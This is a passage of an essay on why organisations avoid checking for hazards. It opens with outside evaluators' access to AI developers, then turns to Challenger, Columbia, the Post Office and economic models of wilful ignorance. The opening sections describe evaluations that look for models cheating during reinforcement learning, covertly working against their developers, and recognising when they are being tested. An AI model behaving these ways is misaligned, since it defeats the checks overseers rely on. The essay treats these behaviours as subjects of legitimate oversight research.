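In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work began before the September pledge and was separate from it, but it gives some idea of what good access can achieve. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

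Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. METR told readers that the redacted material included some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk", as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how developers test their models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI said the four would get "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

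Two of the agreements involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. A model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. The table combines terms from thezvi, which quotes the parties' statements at length, with details from ITPro, Mother Jones, Infobae and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

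| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own checks miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests after training? | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? |
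| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Access | Selected models and snapshots, and relevant code, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
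| What OpenAI may withhold | Information that is technically infeasible to share, or that threatens security or intellectual property | Not reported | Anything it has not approved in advance | Not reported |
| Who chooses the staff interviewed | OpenAI, though Apollo may suggest people | Not reported | OpenAI approves them | Not reported |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | May publish findings | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

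Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not withhold information or request a redaction merely because the information is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The terms are stricter for interviews. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

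Goodfire's agreement looks more like a contract to help OpenAI's researchers than an inspection. Such help can still make models safer, but the public learns little from it about whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

### How the terms compare with METR's proposal

On 14 October METR had published its own recommendations for how developers should work with outside assessors. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it asked for about as much access to code (including training code) and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have.

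METR also proposed three broad subjects for assessment: a developer's internal incidents, together with the possibility that training hides evidence of worse behaviour; whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm; and how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers much less. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example.

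The rules for Apollo's interviews also differ from what METR proposed. Apollo's staff may discuss confidential subjects only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and Infobae reports that formal conversations must go on record. An employee who doubts a safeguard may be much less candid under those conditions, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three colleagues over their contact with an outsider.

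None of the four agreements directly covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi pointed out. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover that company's practices. thezvi also noted that evaluators could not use OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce said its pilot did not offer employee-like access.

The November terms therefore fell short of Altman's promise, at least as most people would understand it. OpenAI described them as a first phase and linked them to the White House Accord, which had set no standard of access. OpenAI and Transluce both intend to carry out a second assessment with deeper access. It makes sense to test the security arrangements on a small scale before letting outsiders see more, and nobody had forced OpenAI to admit anyone. But Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small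 improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment.

### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to Infobae, experts outside both organisations told TechCrunch that this scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' goals.

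Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and the monitoring systems, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

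The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Chen confirmed that the run was a reinforcement learning run, which is one stage of training, and described the access as a starting point. The accounts differ mainly over whether OpenAI would grant more access, and the public evidence does not settle that. Neither side had identified a particular request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Meinke's complaint would be strong if OpenAI had refused a request from Apollo for records of other training runs or of models in use inside the company. If Apollo had not yet asked, Chen would have a fair point, although permission to ask is of little use without some rule about when OpenAI must agree.

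Apollo had said that the terms it accepted did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and had called the pilot a first step towards broader access. The agreement limited Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, so OpenAI had some basis for reading it narrowly. But the question OpenAI had announced for Apollo was much wider than a single training run.

Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, argued in a memo that Apollo's access was less than OpenAI had advertised and not enough for what Apollo was supposed to check. Nightingale's researchers expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

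### Why a narrow scope may settle nothing

Apollo's task was to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Three of these claims are that something does not happen, so an evaluator can support them only by checking most of the places where a counterexample might be. Records from a single training run help most with the claim about training, but they contain very little evidence about what models did later, when OpenAI's staff were using them.

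Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that one of ten parts of training rewards subversion, and each part is equally likely to be the faulty one. If the evaluator checks one part perfectly and finds nothing, the chance of a fault somewhere falls only to about 28%. After nine clean parts, it falls to about 4%.

OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is probably a better place to look than a part chosen at random. If that run accounted for half of the original 30% suspicion, a clean result would lower the suspicion to about 18%. That is useful, but few people would call it enough to support the claim. A narrow inspection can therefore be a reasonable way to find faults without being a good basis for reassurance.

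More tests would not fully make up for the missing records, because models can increasingly recognise tests, as Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out. An evaluator would still need to see records of ordinary use or examine the model's internals.

An investigation's scope can also exclude the cause of a problem. The Post Office objected when Second Sight moved from examining the Horizon software to examining prosecutions. Similarly, an evaluator who may study only one training run might find that a model cheats but be unable to check whether managers knew, or whether other models had learned to do the same.

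### What the right to report limits adds

If an evaluator cannot say what it was unable to check, readers may take a lack of findings as a sign of safety. The developer could also truthfully announce that independent experts had assessed its model, even if those experts had seen almost nothing relevant. Apollo's agreement reduces these risks by letting Apollo list the questions it could not assess and describe how OpenAI's restrictions affected its answers.

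The evaluator's right to report a refusal also gives the developer a reason to share more, because journalists and regulators may ask about the document it withheld. The pressure is limited, since readers still cannot tell whether the document contained a trade secret or evidence of a serious fault.

It is also easier for evaluators to give a short list of what they did not see than to justify each disclosure. An evaluator quoted in *total research transparency would be nice*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that evaluators such as METR have to explain in advance how each piece of information they want to publish bears on misalignment. That is difficult in a young field, where nobody yet knows which details will matter.

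The right matters only if evaluators are willing to use it. METR and Redwood admitted that concern about future invitations affected how they wrote about Hugging Face, and Apollo will presumably want to work with OpenAI again. Meinke nevertheless went public before Apollo published either of its two reports, while OpenAI could still widen the scope.

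## How organisation researchers explain it

Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's terms whether the company was only protecting its designs or also preferred to leave some questions unanswered. Sociologists and management researchers have argued about the same ambiguity in other organisations since the 1970s. Some think people who decline to look mostly do so in good faith, because their ordinary work has led them to believe there is nothing to find. Others think people often decline because the answer would cause them trouble.

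### Warnings that do not fit

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied the reports of public inquiries and concluded that disasters usually have a long "incubation period", during which small events contradict what an organisation believes about its hazards. People explain each event away or never connect it with the others, so the belief survives until an accident disproves it. Macrae (2007), in *Interrogating the Unknown*, traces the problem Turner describes to a failure to reconsider basic beliefs when events contradict them.

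Turner was particularly interested in warnings from outsiders. In 1966 a tip of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. Residents had complained about the tip, but National Coal Board officials assumed they understood tips better than the residents did. That kind of assumption is hard to give up because specialists usually do know more than the public about their own equipment.

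Turner's explanation fits best when earlier events contradicted what the organisation believed and the organisation judged outsiders' warnings by who sent them. Both were largely true of the Post Office, which had blamed a software fault on barcode scanners and subpostmasters' missing money on theft. The explanation fits Columbia less well, because the people who wanted pictures of the wing were NASA's own engineers and contractors.

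### How a fault comes to seem normal

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent years studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She had expected to find misconduct. In an account quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that NASA's staff had followed the rules in each case. She later worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and compared the two accidents.

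The comparison, by Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how engineers and managers can come to accept a fault without anyone deciding to take a large risk:

1. A part performs differently from its design. Engineers study the problem and judge that it is safe to continue, and nothing bad happens.
2. That judgement becomes a precedent, so they compare the next fault with the last one they accepted instead of with the original design.
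3. More successes follow, and the people who made the earlier judgements become committed to them.
4. Newcomers who object learn the reasoning behind the practice and usually go along with it.

The warnings along the way are hard to interpret. They may be mixed, as when a flight with damage is followed by one without and the engineers conclude that they have fixed the fault. They may be weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expects them to recur. Or they may be so frequent that engineers take the damage as a sign that the machine is working as predicted.

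Vaughan thinks that pressure to keep to the schedule reinforced this process at NASA. The agency always stopped flying to repair a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be surviving it, the schedule and budget left no room for the thorough analysis needed to find out whether the danger was real.

Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Nobody at NASA concealed the damage to Challenger's seals or the loss of foam from Columbia's fuel tank. Before each launch, NASA examined the engineers' assessments in a four-tier review, but senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information and analysis. Each accepted assessment became part of the basis for the next.

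NASA's internal safety organisation relied on the agency for its money and authority and could not run its own tests to challenge an assessment. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

Structural secrecy is a good explanation when doubts exist lower in the organisation but only the conclusions reach the top. This happened during Columbia's flight, when managers heard a short spoken summary of an analysis that its authors had presented with many reservations. It explains much less about Titan, because Stockton Rush heard the objections himself.

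### The evidence missing before Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. On some earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a problem engineers called blow-by. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had a task force working on the problem full time. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's engineers, had warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

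On the evening before the launch, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch unless the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the ring temperature on the coldest flight so far, which had suffered severe blow-by. The engineers expected Challenger's rings to be at 27 to 29°F.

Their evidence looked thin. The chart of ring temperatures covered only two earlier flights, and the second had blow-by at 75°F. It also listed four test motors that had fired at 47 to 52°F without any blow-by. Boisjoly thought these tests were misleading because, before firing the motors, workers had repaired holes in the putty that protected the rings. Still, anyone reading the chart could reasonably doubt that cold was to blame.

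The chart left out all the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all 24 earlier flights. Rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. All the earlier flights were far warmer than 29°F, so the comparison could not show what would happen at that temperature, but it was much better evidence than two flights that seemed to contradict each other.

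The statistician Edward Tufte argued that NASA would probably have decided differently if it had seen the complete data. Aerossurance points out that it is unclear how much of that data anyone had collected in one place by then. The commission blamed managers and engineers for not analysing the flight history carefully. Vaughan's account suggests, more sympathetically, that the engineers had seen the damage one flight at a time and often believed they understood it or had fixed it. They would then have had little reason to compare every flight by temperature.

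But at least one engineer had noticed that he needed more information. During the conference, NASA asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concerns. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls replying that he could not, and that he had been trying to get more data since the previous October. His account makes it less likely that the gap was simply an oversight, but it doesn't establish that anyone wanted the gap to remain, because it doesn't explain why the data never came.

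Larry Mulloy of NASA called the engineers' data inconclusive. Boisjoly thought that this alone should have stopped the launch, because NASA normally required proof that a flight was safe. Thiokol's managers instead asked for a break, excluded the engineers from the final discussion and vote, and recommended launching. Uncertainty weakened the case of the people who were worried, as it did with Columbia 17 years later.

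### Why doubts go no further

Ron Westrum, another American sociologist, classified organisations by how their members treat information. In a "pathological" organisation, managers use information for their own power and punish people who bring bad news. In a "bureaucratic" one, a warning goes to the department responsible and tends to stay there, and people usually fix only the fault that was reported. In a "generative" one, people seek out whoever has the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank, and ask whether the same fault exists elsewhere.

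These types often describe particular responses better than whole organisations. NASA behaved bureaucratically in 1983 when it repaired a shuttle's tiles and closed the problem without recording any fix to the foam that had hit them. OceanGate dismissed people who objected to its hull, which Westrum would call pathological, but some of its staff said it encouraged reports about other dangers. Almost any organisation looks pathological when judged only by its worst decision, so anyone using the types to explain an accident needs evidence of how managers usually treated bad news.

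Westrum also described the "fallacy of centrality", in which someone well placed to hear about a problem assumes that they would already know if it were serious. In his example, paediatricians were slow to recognise violence by parents against small children, partly because they thought they would have been aware of it. Diligent and honest people can make this mistake. A good position and long experience make it more likely, because the absence of reports then seems more convincing.

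Linda Ham is only a partial example of a manager who relied on silence instead of asking, because she did ask several people during Columbia's flight whether anyone needed pictures.

The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) explained in *Organizational Silence* why employees may not report what they know. Their explanation starts with managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and give employees few ways to raise criticism. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. The managers then hear little criticism, which they may mistake for agreement.

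Rodney Rocha of NASA decided not to send his email of protest, which is good evidence for this explanation. Challenger is more complicated, because Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson did argue their case directly to their managers during the break. Boisjoly recalled that Thompson stopped when he saw the general manager's unfriendly expression and realised that nobody was listening. Boisjoly then showed the managers photographs of the blow-by, but he also gave up when they would not discuss them.

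He had received what he called a "scolding look" earlier in the conference, when he told NASA about the data he had been unable to get. These impressions come from an angry participant, so they are weak evidence of what the managers intended, but they are better evidence of why the engineers stopped talking. A record of only who objected at the end of the meeting would have left out most of this.

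Silence cannot explain a refusal by someone who had already heard the objections, as Rush had at OceanGate.

### When not knowing is useful

*Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) summarises the sociologist Linsey McGoey's argument that disregarding knowledge can be a deliberate tactic for preserving an organisation's routines and protecting its structure from disruption. People who would lose by a finding avoid producing it or keep the question open. They can then carry on as before and, if something goes wrong, say that nobody knew.

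McGoey and William Davies applied this to the 2008 financial crisis. Silence about the warning signs allowed profitable business to continue, and afterwards people cited the same silence to excuse their failure to act.

The best evidence for McGoey's explanation would be a document from the time in which someone discusses the trouble an answer would cause. A pattern of investigating only when the answer is likely to be welcome would also support it. Showing that the ignorance turned out to be useful isn't enough, because a manager who never thought about a hazard may also benefit from not having known about it. Willingness to pay for an independent check would count against the explanation, provided the checker could see the relevant records and publish the result.

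Alvesson and colleagues think much of this behaviour needs no planning by leaders. In their view, individuals and groups avoid particular questions for many reasons, including career worries, workload, loyalty to colleagues and a wish to protect their self-esteem. An employee might think a question is somebody else's job, or that asking it would only create more work. Many small decisions like these can leave an organisation ignorant of something important, even if none of its leaders wanted that.

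Some organisation researchers distinguish how strongly somebody wants not to know from how hard it would be to find out. They give the example of two people at an investment bank before the financial crisis. A new trader selling complicated housing securities might have had little wish to remain ignorant but found the products very hard to understand. A senior partner could have understood the risks fairly easily but might have had a strong reason not to try. Neither understood the risks, but training would have helped the trader much more than the partner.

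A small change may be enough to make an organisation look for an answer if its wish not to know is weak and the answer is easy to get. Alvesson and colleagues cite research on an elementary school whose head had not checked whether teachers were meeting the school's claims about accountability. A new head simply visited the classrooms. The refusal to photograph Columbia may have been a similar case, since Wayne Hale had already contacted the military and another manager might have let him continue.

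This account suits large organisations, where people rarely share a single motive. But it is hard to disprove, because the researchers based it on earlier literature and their own long experience of organisations, and because an observer can explain nearly any unasked question by supposing a stronger wish not to know or a greater difficulty in finding out. It can be tested when circumstances change. If a new manager or a cheaper test leads at once to an enquiry, the old obstacle was probably weak, but if people still refuse when the test is free and easy, they probably do not want the answer.

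### Good faith or convenience

Vaughan and McGoey disagree most about motive. Vaughan explains how conscientious people can follow the rules and still fail to see a danger, while McGoey emphasises what people gain by not seeing it. All six cases contain some evidence for each view.

| Case | Evidence of good faith | Evidence that not knowing was useful |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | The engineers' own analysis had not shown a safety problem | Ham was worried about the argument for launching the next shuttle |
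| Fukushima | Engineers who accepted the tsunami estimate felt no urgency | TEPCO's slides called showing the results to outside experts a "risk" |
| Post Office | Rod Ismay apparently believed that Horizon was sound | He warned that a review could halt prosecutions |
| Titan | Rush dived in the submersible himself | He thought classification would cost too much and take too long |
| AI models before release | Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had given no formal assessment | The release went ahead on time without one |
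| Evaluators inside AI companies | OpenAI let outsiders in without any legal duty to do so | OpenAI could limit which staff Apollo interviewed |

The evidence in the last column varies in strength. Ismay directly linked a review to its consequences for the Post Office, which is close to the document needed to support McGoey's explanation. The evidence about Ham is weaker because she was responsible for the next launch and had to think about it. Anthropic's release of its model without Apollo's assessment is not in itself evidence of motive. The limits on interviews at OpenAI mainly affected what outsiders could learn, so they are better evidence of secrecy than of the company's own ignorance.

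Both explanations can be true of the same person, as they may have been of Ismay. Vaughan's theory helps to explain where confidence like his comes from, and McGoey's helps to explain why someone would leave it untested. People can sincerely believe something that also suits them, so it is more useful to look at what they did when they had an easy chance to check it.

Clearer data and better ways to raise doubts should help prevent another refusal to check for a hazard if engineers and managers are acting in good faith. But managers who benefit from not knowing may ignore the data or stop people from raising doubts, so somebody else needs the power to order the check.

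### Investigators who distrust their own knowledge

Carl Macrae spent three years studying airline safety investigators, mainly at one large British airline. He interviewed them, watched them work for about 400 hours, and sat with them as they assessed 464 incident reports. Staff had to tell an independent unit about anything that might affect safety. The unit received about 9,000 reports a year, or roughly eight to ten per working day for each person on its team of four or five, so it could not investigate everything.

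They assumed that their own knowledge was incomplete and often wrong. If few reports came in during a week, they suspected that they were not hearing about problems, which is the opposite of Westrum's fallacy. When a serious problem surprised them, they blamed themselves, because it meant that their understanding had been wrong for some time.

Macrae found four ways in which they turned a minor report into a reason to investigate:

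- They connected it with a past accident. When a crew distracted by a suspected wiper fault used nearly the whole of a wet runway, an investigator thought of another airline's aircraft that had run off the end of one.
- They looked for a common cause behind different events. Two might be enough for them to speak of a "trend".
- They noticed when something did not match their expectations.
- They looked for features that they had not seen before.

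In one case, a crew abandoned a take-off because of a warning that part of an engine was spinning too fast. Engineers had the crew run the engine twice on the ground, then cleared the aircraft to leave. The sequence was typical, but the investigator thought there should have been other checks. He made some calls and found that the airline's engine specialists were not happy with the advice either. NASA's managers could have settled some of their questions about Columbia with a few calls to the right people.

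The investigators had advantages over NASA's engineers. They worked in a unit set up to look for problems, and they could begin an enquiry without first proving that the aircraft was unsafe. Macrae's study is good evidence that people can work this way under a heavy workload, but it does not measure how many accidents they prevented. Their habit of seeing a trend in two events must also have produced some false alarms.

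### Reports that did not lead to action

Organisations can collect reports of a hazard without acting on them. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters there for more than three decades, according to an essay The New Atlantis published two weeks later, *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone*. Reports from 1991 and 1993 both described an accident "waiting to happen".

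Reporters at The Washington Post used public information to show that the helicopter route and the landing path came within 15 feet of each other vertically. They also examined the flights of a single recent day and found that several landing aircraft had entered the helicopter route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, could have done the same analysis at any time. It closed the route to nearly all helicopters two days after the collision.

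Vaughan's explanation fits this history well. A pilot wrote in 2013 that what would be alarming anywhere else "has become commonplace" at the airport. US airlines had gone 15 years without a major fatal crash, which would have made the arrangement look safer than it was. The FAA may have had another reason not to look closely, because military and government users wanted the helicopter route and members of Congress wanted more flights. An analysis showing that the two could not safely share the airspace would have started a dispute that the FAA had limited power to settle.

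The essay appeared before the official investigation finished, so it is better evidence that warnings existed than of why officials did not act on them. It also omits how many similar warnings the FAA received about other airports.

### The refusals that nobody studies

Ari Schulman raises this problem in his own essay and calls it "disastership bias". People hear about the predictions of disaster that come true, but rarely about those that don't or that somebody acts on in time. Most research on declining to look has the same weakness, since Turner and Vaughan both began with accidents.

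Suppose that ten of 10,000 projects end in disaster and that managers had refused a test in nine of those ten. How damning this is depends on how often managers refused tests in the projects that went well.

| Safe projects with a refused test | Disasters after a refusal | Disasters without a refusal | Difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89% | 0.011% | About 80 times |
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.05% | About twice |

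A researcher who studies only the ten disasters cannot tell which of these two possibilities is true. The Macondo case hints that harmless refusals may be common. The chief counsel thought that most operators would have skipped the cement log at that stage, and most wells do not blow out.

A related problem is that investigators can infer a bad "safety culture" from an accident and then use it to explain the same accident. In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015), Barry Strauch, who worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board but was giving his own views, argues that investigators should not try to assess safety culture directly. He points out that researchers do not agree on a definition. Questionnaires may record attitudes that the accident has changed, and investigators do not have time to live among the workforce for long enough to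 understand its culture.

He describes a cargo ship that hit a bridge in Kentucky in 2012. Before the accident, its owner had exceeded the legal requirements in several ways, and audits had found only minor faults. Afterwards, investigators concluded that the good record and the precautions had made the company complacent. They may have been right, because the crew's practices were worse than the company believed. But an explanation that treats both good and bad safety records as signs of danger needs evidence other than the record itself.

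Researchers can answer part of this criticism by studying organisations that have not had a disaster. Macrae's research, for example, did not begin with an accident at the airline he studied. Strauch reports that a study of US nuclear plants found a moderate link between employees' answers about safety and measures such as unplanned shutdowns and inspectors' findings. However, Stian Antonsen found that a survey taken on an offshore platform before an accident had missed problems discovered afterwards, so surveys may be poor at finding the beliefs that Vaughan describes.

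Vaughan acknowledges the bias too, noting that after Columbia it was easy to see what NASA's reforms following Challenger had failed to prevent, while any mistakes they had prevented went unnoticed. Her theory does not depend entirely on counting accidents, because researchers can use documents written before a launch to tell whether engineers judged a fault against the design or against the last fault they had accepted, however the flight ended. But researchers cannot tell from these documents how often judging faults against previously accepted ones leads to disaster.

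Strauch proposes examining specific decisions instead. He says investigators should identify an organisational error, then ask whether the accident would have happened without it and whether managers acted against information they had or against something self-evident, or failed to act when they should have. He applies this to the 2009 collision of two Washington subway trains, which killed nine people. The transit authority knew that a section of track did not reliably detect trains, even after repairs, but did not slow the trains there.

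This method is fairer to managers than a general verdict on their culture. It is harder to apply when they declined to look, because they then had less information that they could be accused of ignoring. On the day NASA cancelled its request for pictures, its managers had at least received a written warning that foam could damage the shuttle's critical areas. TEPCO's executives had a disputed estimate and an unfinished study, so an investigator would first have to decide whether they should have waited for the study's results.

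## When not knowing pays: liability, incentives and experiments

An organisation that never ran a test cannot be accused of ignoring the result. If courts treat it more leniently for that reason, it can save money by not testing, even when its managers fully understand the risk. People rarely state such motives in writing as plainly as Rod Ismay did when he warned the Post Office that a review could halt prosecutions. Economists have instead used models to work out when a self-interested organisation would prefer not to know.

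### A firm that saves money by not testing

Suppose a firm's product has a hidden fault with probability 0.1. A faulty product does $60 million of harm with probability 0.5, and a sound one does none. Testing for the fault costs the firm $0.5 million, and repairing it costs $20 million.

Without a test, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.5 × 60, or $3 million. If the firm tests and finds the fault, a $20 million repair is worthwhile because it avoids $30 million in expected harm. The expected cost of testing, including any repair, is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 20, or $2.5 million, which saves society $0.5 million.

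The firm's own costs depend on what it would have to pay after an accident.

| What the firm pays if harm occurs | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million in every case | $3 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| $10 million if it did not know of the fault, $60 million if it did | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $10 million in every case | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |

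A firm that pays only $10 million for harm it did not know about saves $2 million on average by not testing. It would still save money on average if it had to pay more for that harm, as long as the amount was below $50 million.

The firm would avoid the test even if it were free. Testing would leave it with an average repair bill of $2 million, compared with an average cost of $0.5 million if it remained ignorant, so it would pay up to $1.5 million to avoid a free test. In ordinary decision theory, a free test never has negative value, because the manager can ignore the result. Here, ignoring the result is expensive, because once the firm knows about the fault, the expected cost of leaving it alone rises from $5 million to $30 million.

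A firm that pays $10 million in every case, perhaps because that is all the money it has, refuses the test for another reason. Even if it found the fault, it would not repair it, because it would expect to pay $5 million for leaving the fault and $20 million for repairing it. Courts could get a rich firm to test by ending the discount for ignorance, but this would not affect a firm that could not pay more anyway.

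### What a court would have to ask

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, modelled how legal rules affect whether people learn about the dangers they create. In the model, someone who might harm others and cannot buy insurance can pay to find out how serious the risk is before choosing precautions. Under strict liability, they must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. They therefore gather information whenever it is worth its cost to society, because they would bear all the losses that the information might prevent.

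Many legal systems instead make people pay only if they were negligent. A firm's behaviour under this rule depends on how the court treats ignorance. Suppose the court asks only whether the firm in the example acted reasonably given what it knew. If the firm had not tested, it knew only of an expected loss of $3 million, so it was reasonable not to spend $20 million on a repair. It owes nothing, and saves $2.5 million by not testing.

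The answer changes if the court also asks whether the firm should have tested. The test cost $0.5 million and would have reduced the expected loss and repair costs by $1 million, so skipping it was careless. A firm that expects the court to ask this will test.

The court must estimate, after the accident, how likely the fault had seemed beforehand, which is difficult. The test in the example is worth its price only if the probability of a fault is at least 0.05. A firm can therefore defend its ignorance by arguing that it reasonably thought the probability was lower, and it may have no records that contradict this claim. Hindsight bias weakens this defence because it tends to make the court overestimate how likely the fault had seemed.

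Strict liability avoids this argument, but it works only if the firm can pay and the victims can trace the harm to it. Even then, if an insurer covers all the harm and charges the same premium whether or not the firm tests, the firm has no financial reason to test.

Fukushima also suggests that strict liability is not enough. TEPCO was strictly liable to the victims of an accident, so staying ignorant could not reduce what it would owe them, but it still put off building defences. Its executives may have thought the tsunami too unlikely to matter, and liability does not correct a sincere mistake about the odds. Also, unlike the company, they were personally liable only if they had been at fault.

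### Directors who would rather not hear

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has seen a director try to avoid such knowledge. In *When concerns are blocked*, he describes visiting an oil and gas company to talk about passing bad news upwards. While there, he learned disturbing things about how the company was managing safety, and he emailed a member of the board's health and safety committee whom he already knew. The director was extremely reluctant to talk and asked Hopkins to contact the company's lawyers first, which he refused to do.

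The director eventually spoke to him, after consulting the lawyers himself. Hopkins thought that from then on the company treated the matter as a liability risk and did little about the danger.

Hopkins also cites a report that Boeing's directors were reluctant to know the details of employees' safety concerns because they wanted to limit their personal liability. After two crashes of its 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had reorganised its engineers to report to a chief engineer, who answered directly to the chief executive, and had introduced an anonymous reporting system. According to Hopkins, an expert panel found that employees distrusted the anonymity and preferred to tell their supervisors, but did not consistently hear what happened to those reports. Better channels can get a warning to the board, but they are of limited use if directors do not want the details.

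Hopkins has "no doubt" that this response is widespread among companies. His evidence is one personal experience and a second-hand account of Boeing, which shows that the motive exists but not how common it is. A director who receives an informal allegation also has legitimate reasons to call a lawyer, such as making sure the company keeps a proper record. What Hopkins says happened afterwards is more telling, because the company could have taken legal advice and still investigated the hazard.

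If directors are liable only for what they knew, they have a reason to avoid learning details. A legal duty to ask about serious hazards would weaken that incentive, but it could also produce a lot of paperwork showing that directors had asked.

### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that requiring a company to publish its test results can lead it to test less. In their model, a seller can test a product's quality more easily than its buyers can. Buyers see any results the seller publishes, but they cannot see whether it ran a test and withheld the results.

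Suppose the product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and the test costs very little. If buyers knew nothing about its quality, they would pay the average value, $50. A seller free to hide results could test in secret, publish anything above $50 and stay silent about the rest. The seller would get $75 on average half the time and $50 the other half, for an overall average of $62.50.

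But buyers can also work out that a silent seller probably has a bad result, so they offer less than $50. Sellers with slightly better products then publish their results to avoid the low price, which makes silence look even worse. In the end almost every seller tests and publishes.

Now suppose the law requires a seller to publish any test it runs. If sellers obey, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller ran no test and doesn't know the result, so they go back to paying $50. A seller that tests must publish bad results as well as good ones, so it also receives $50 on average, but it has to pay for the test. It therefore prefers not to test.

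Matthews and Postlewaite found conditions under which buyers would also prefer this ignorance. One is that the information arrives only after the firm has decided what to produce, so it cannot improve the product. The result therefore has little bearing on hazards that someone could still fix, and it leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

The model also depends on buyers understanding why a seller is silent, which few can do when the product is a complicated machine. But its main point applies outside markets too, because a duty to disclose information discourages people from obtaining it. Regulators can avoid this problem by requiring testing as well as disclosure, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

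Even then, the details of the test matter. *Test Design*, a later study of sellers who choose what to test and disclose, predicts that pass-or-fail certificates will dominate such markets. It also finds that a public authority could make the information more useful by raising the standard for a pass. Otherwise, a firm that chooses its own test can honestly pass one that leaves the most important question unanswered, as OceanGate did when it pressure-tested Titan's second hull.

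### Meta's Project Mercury

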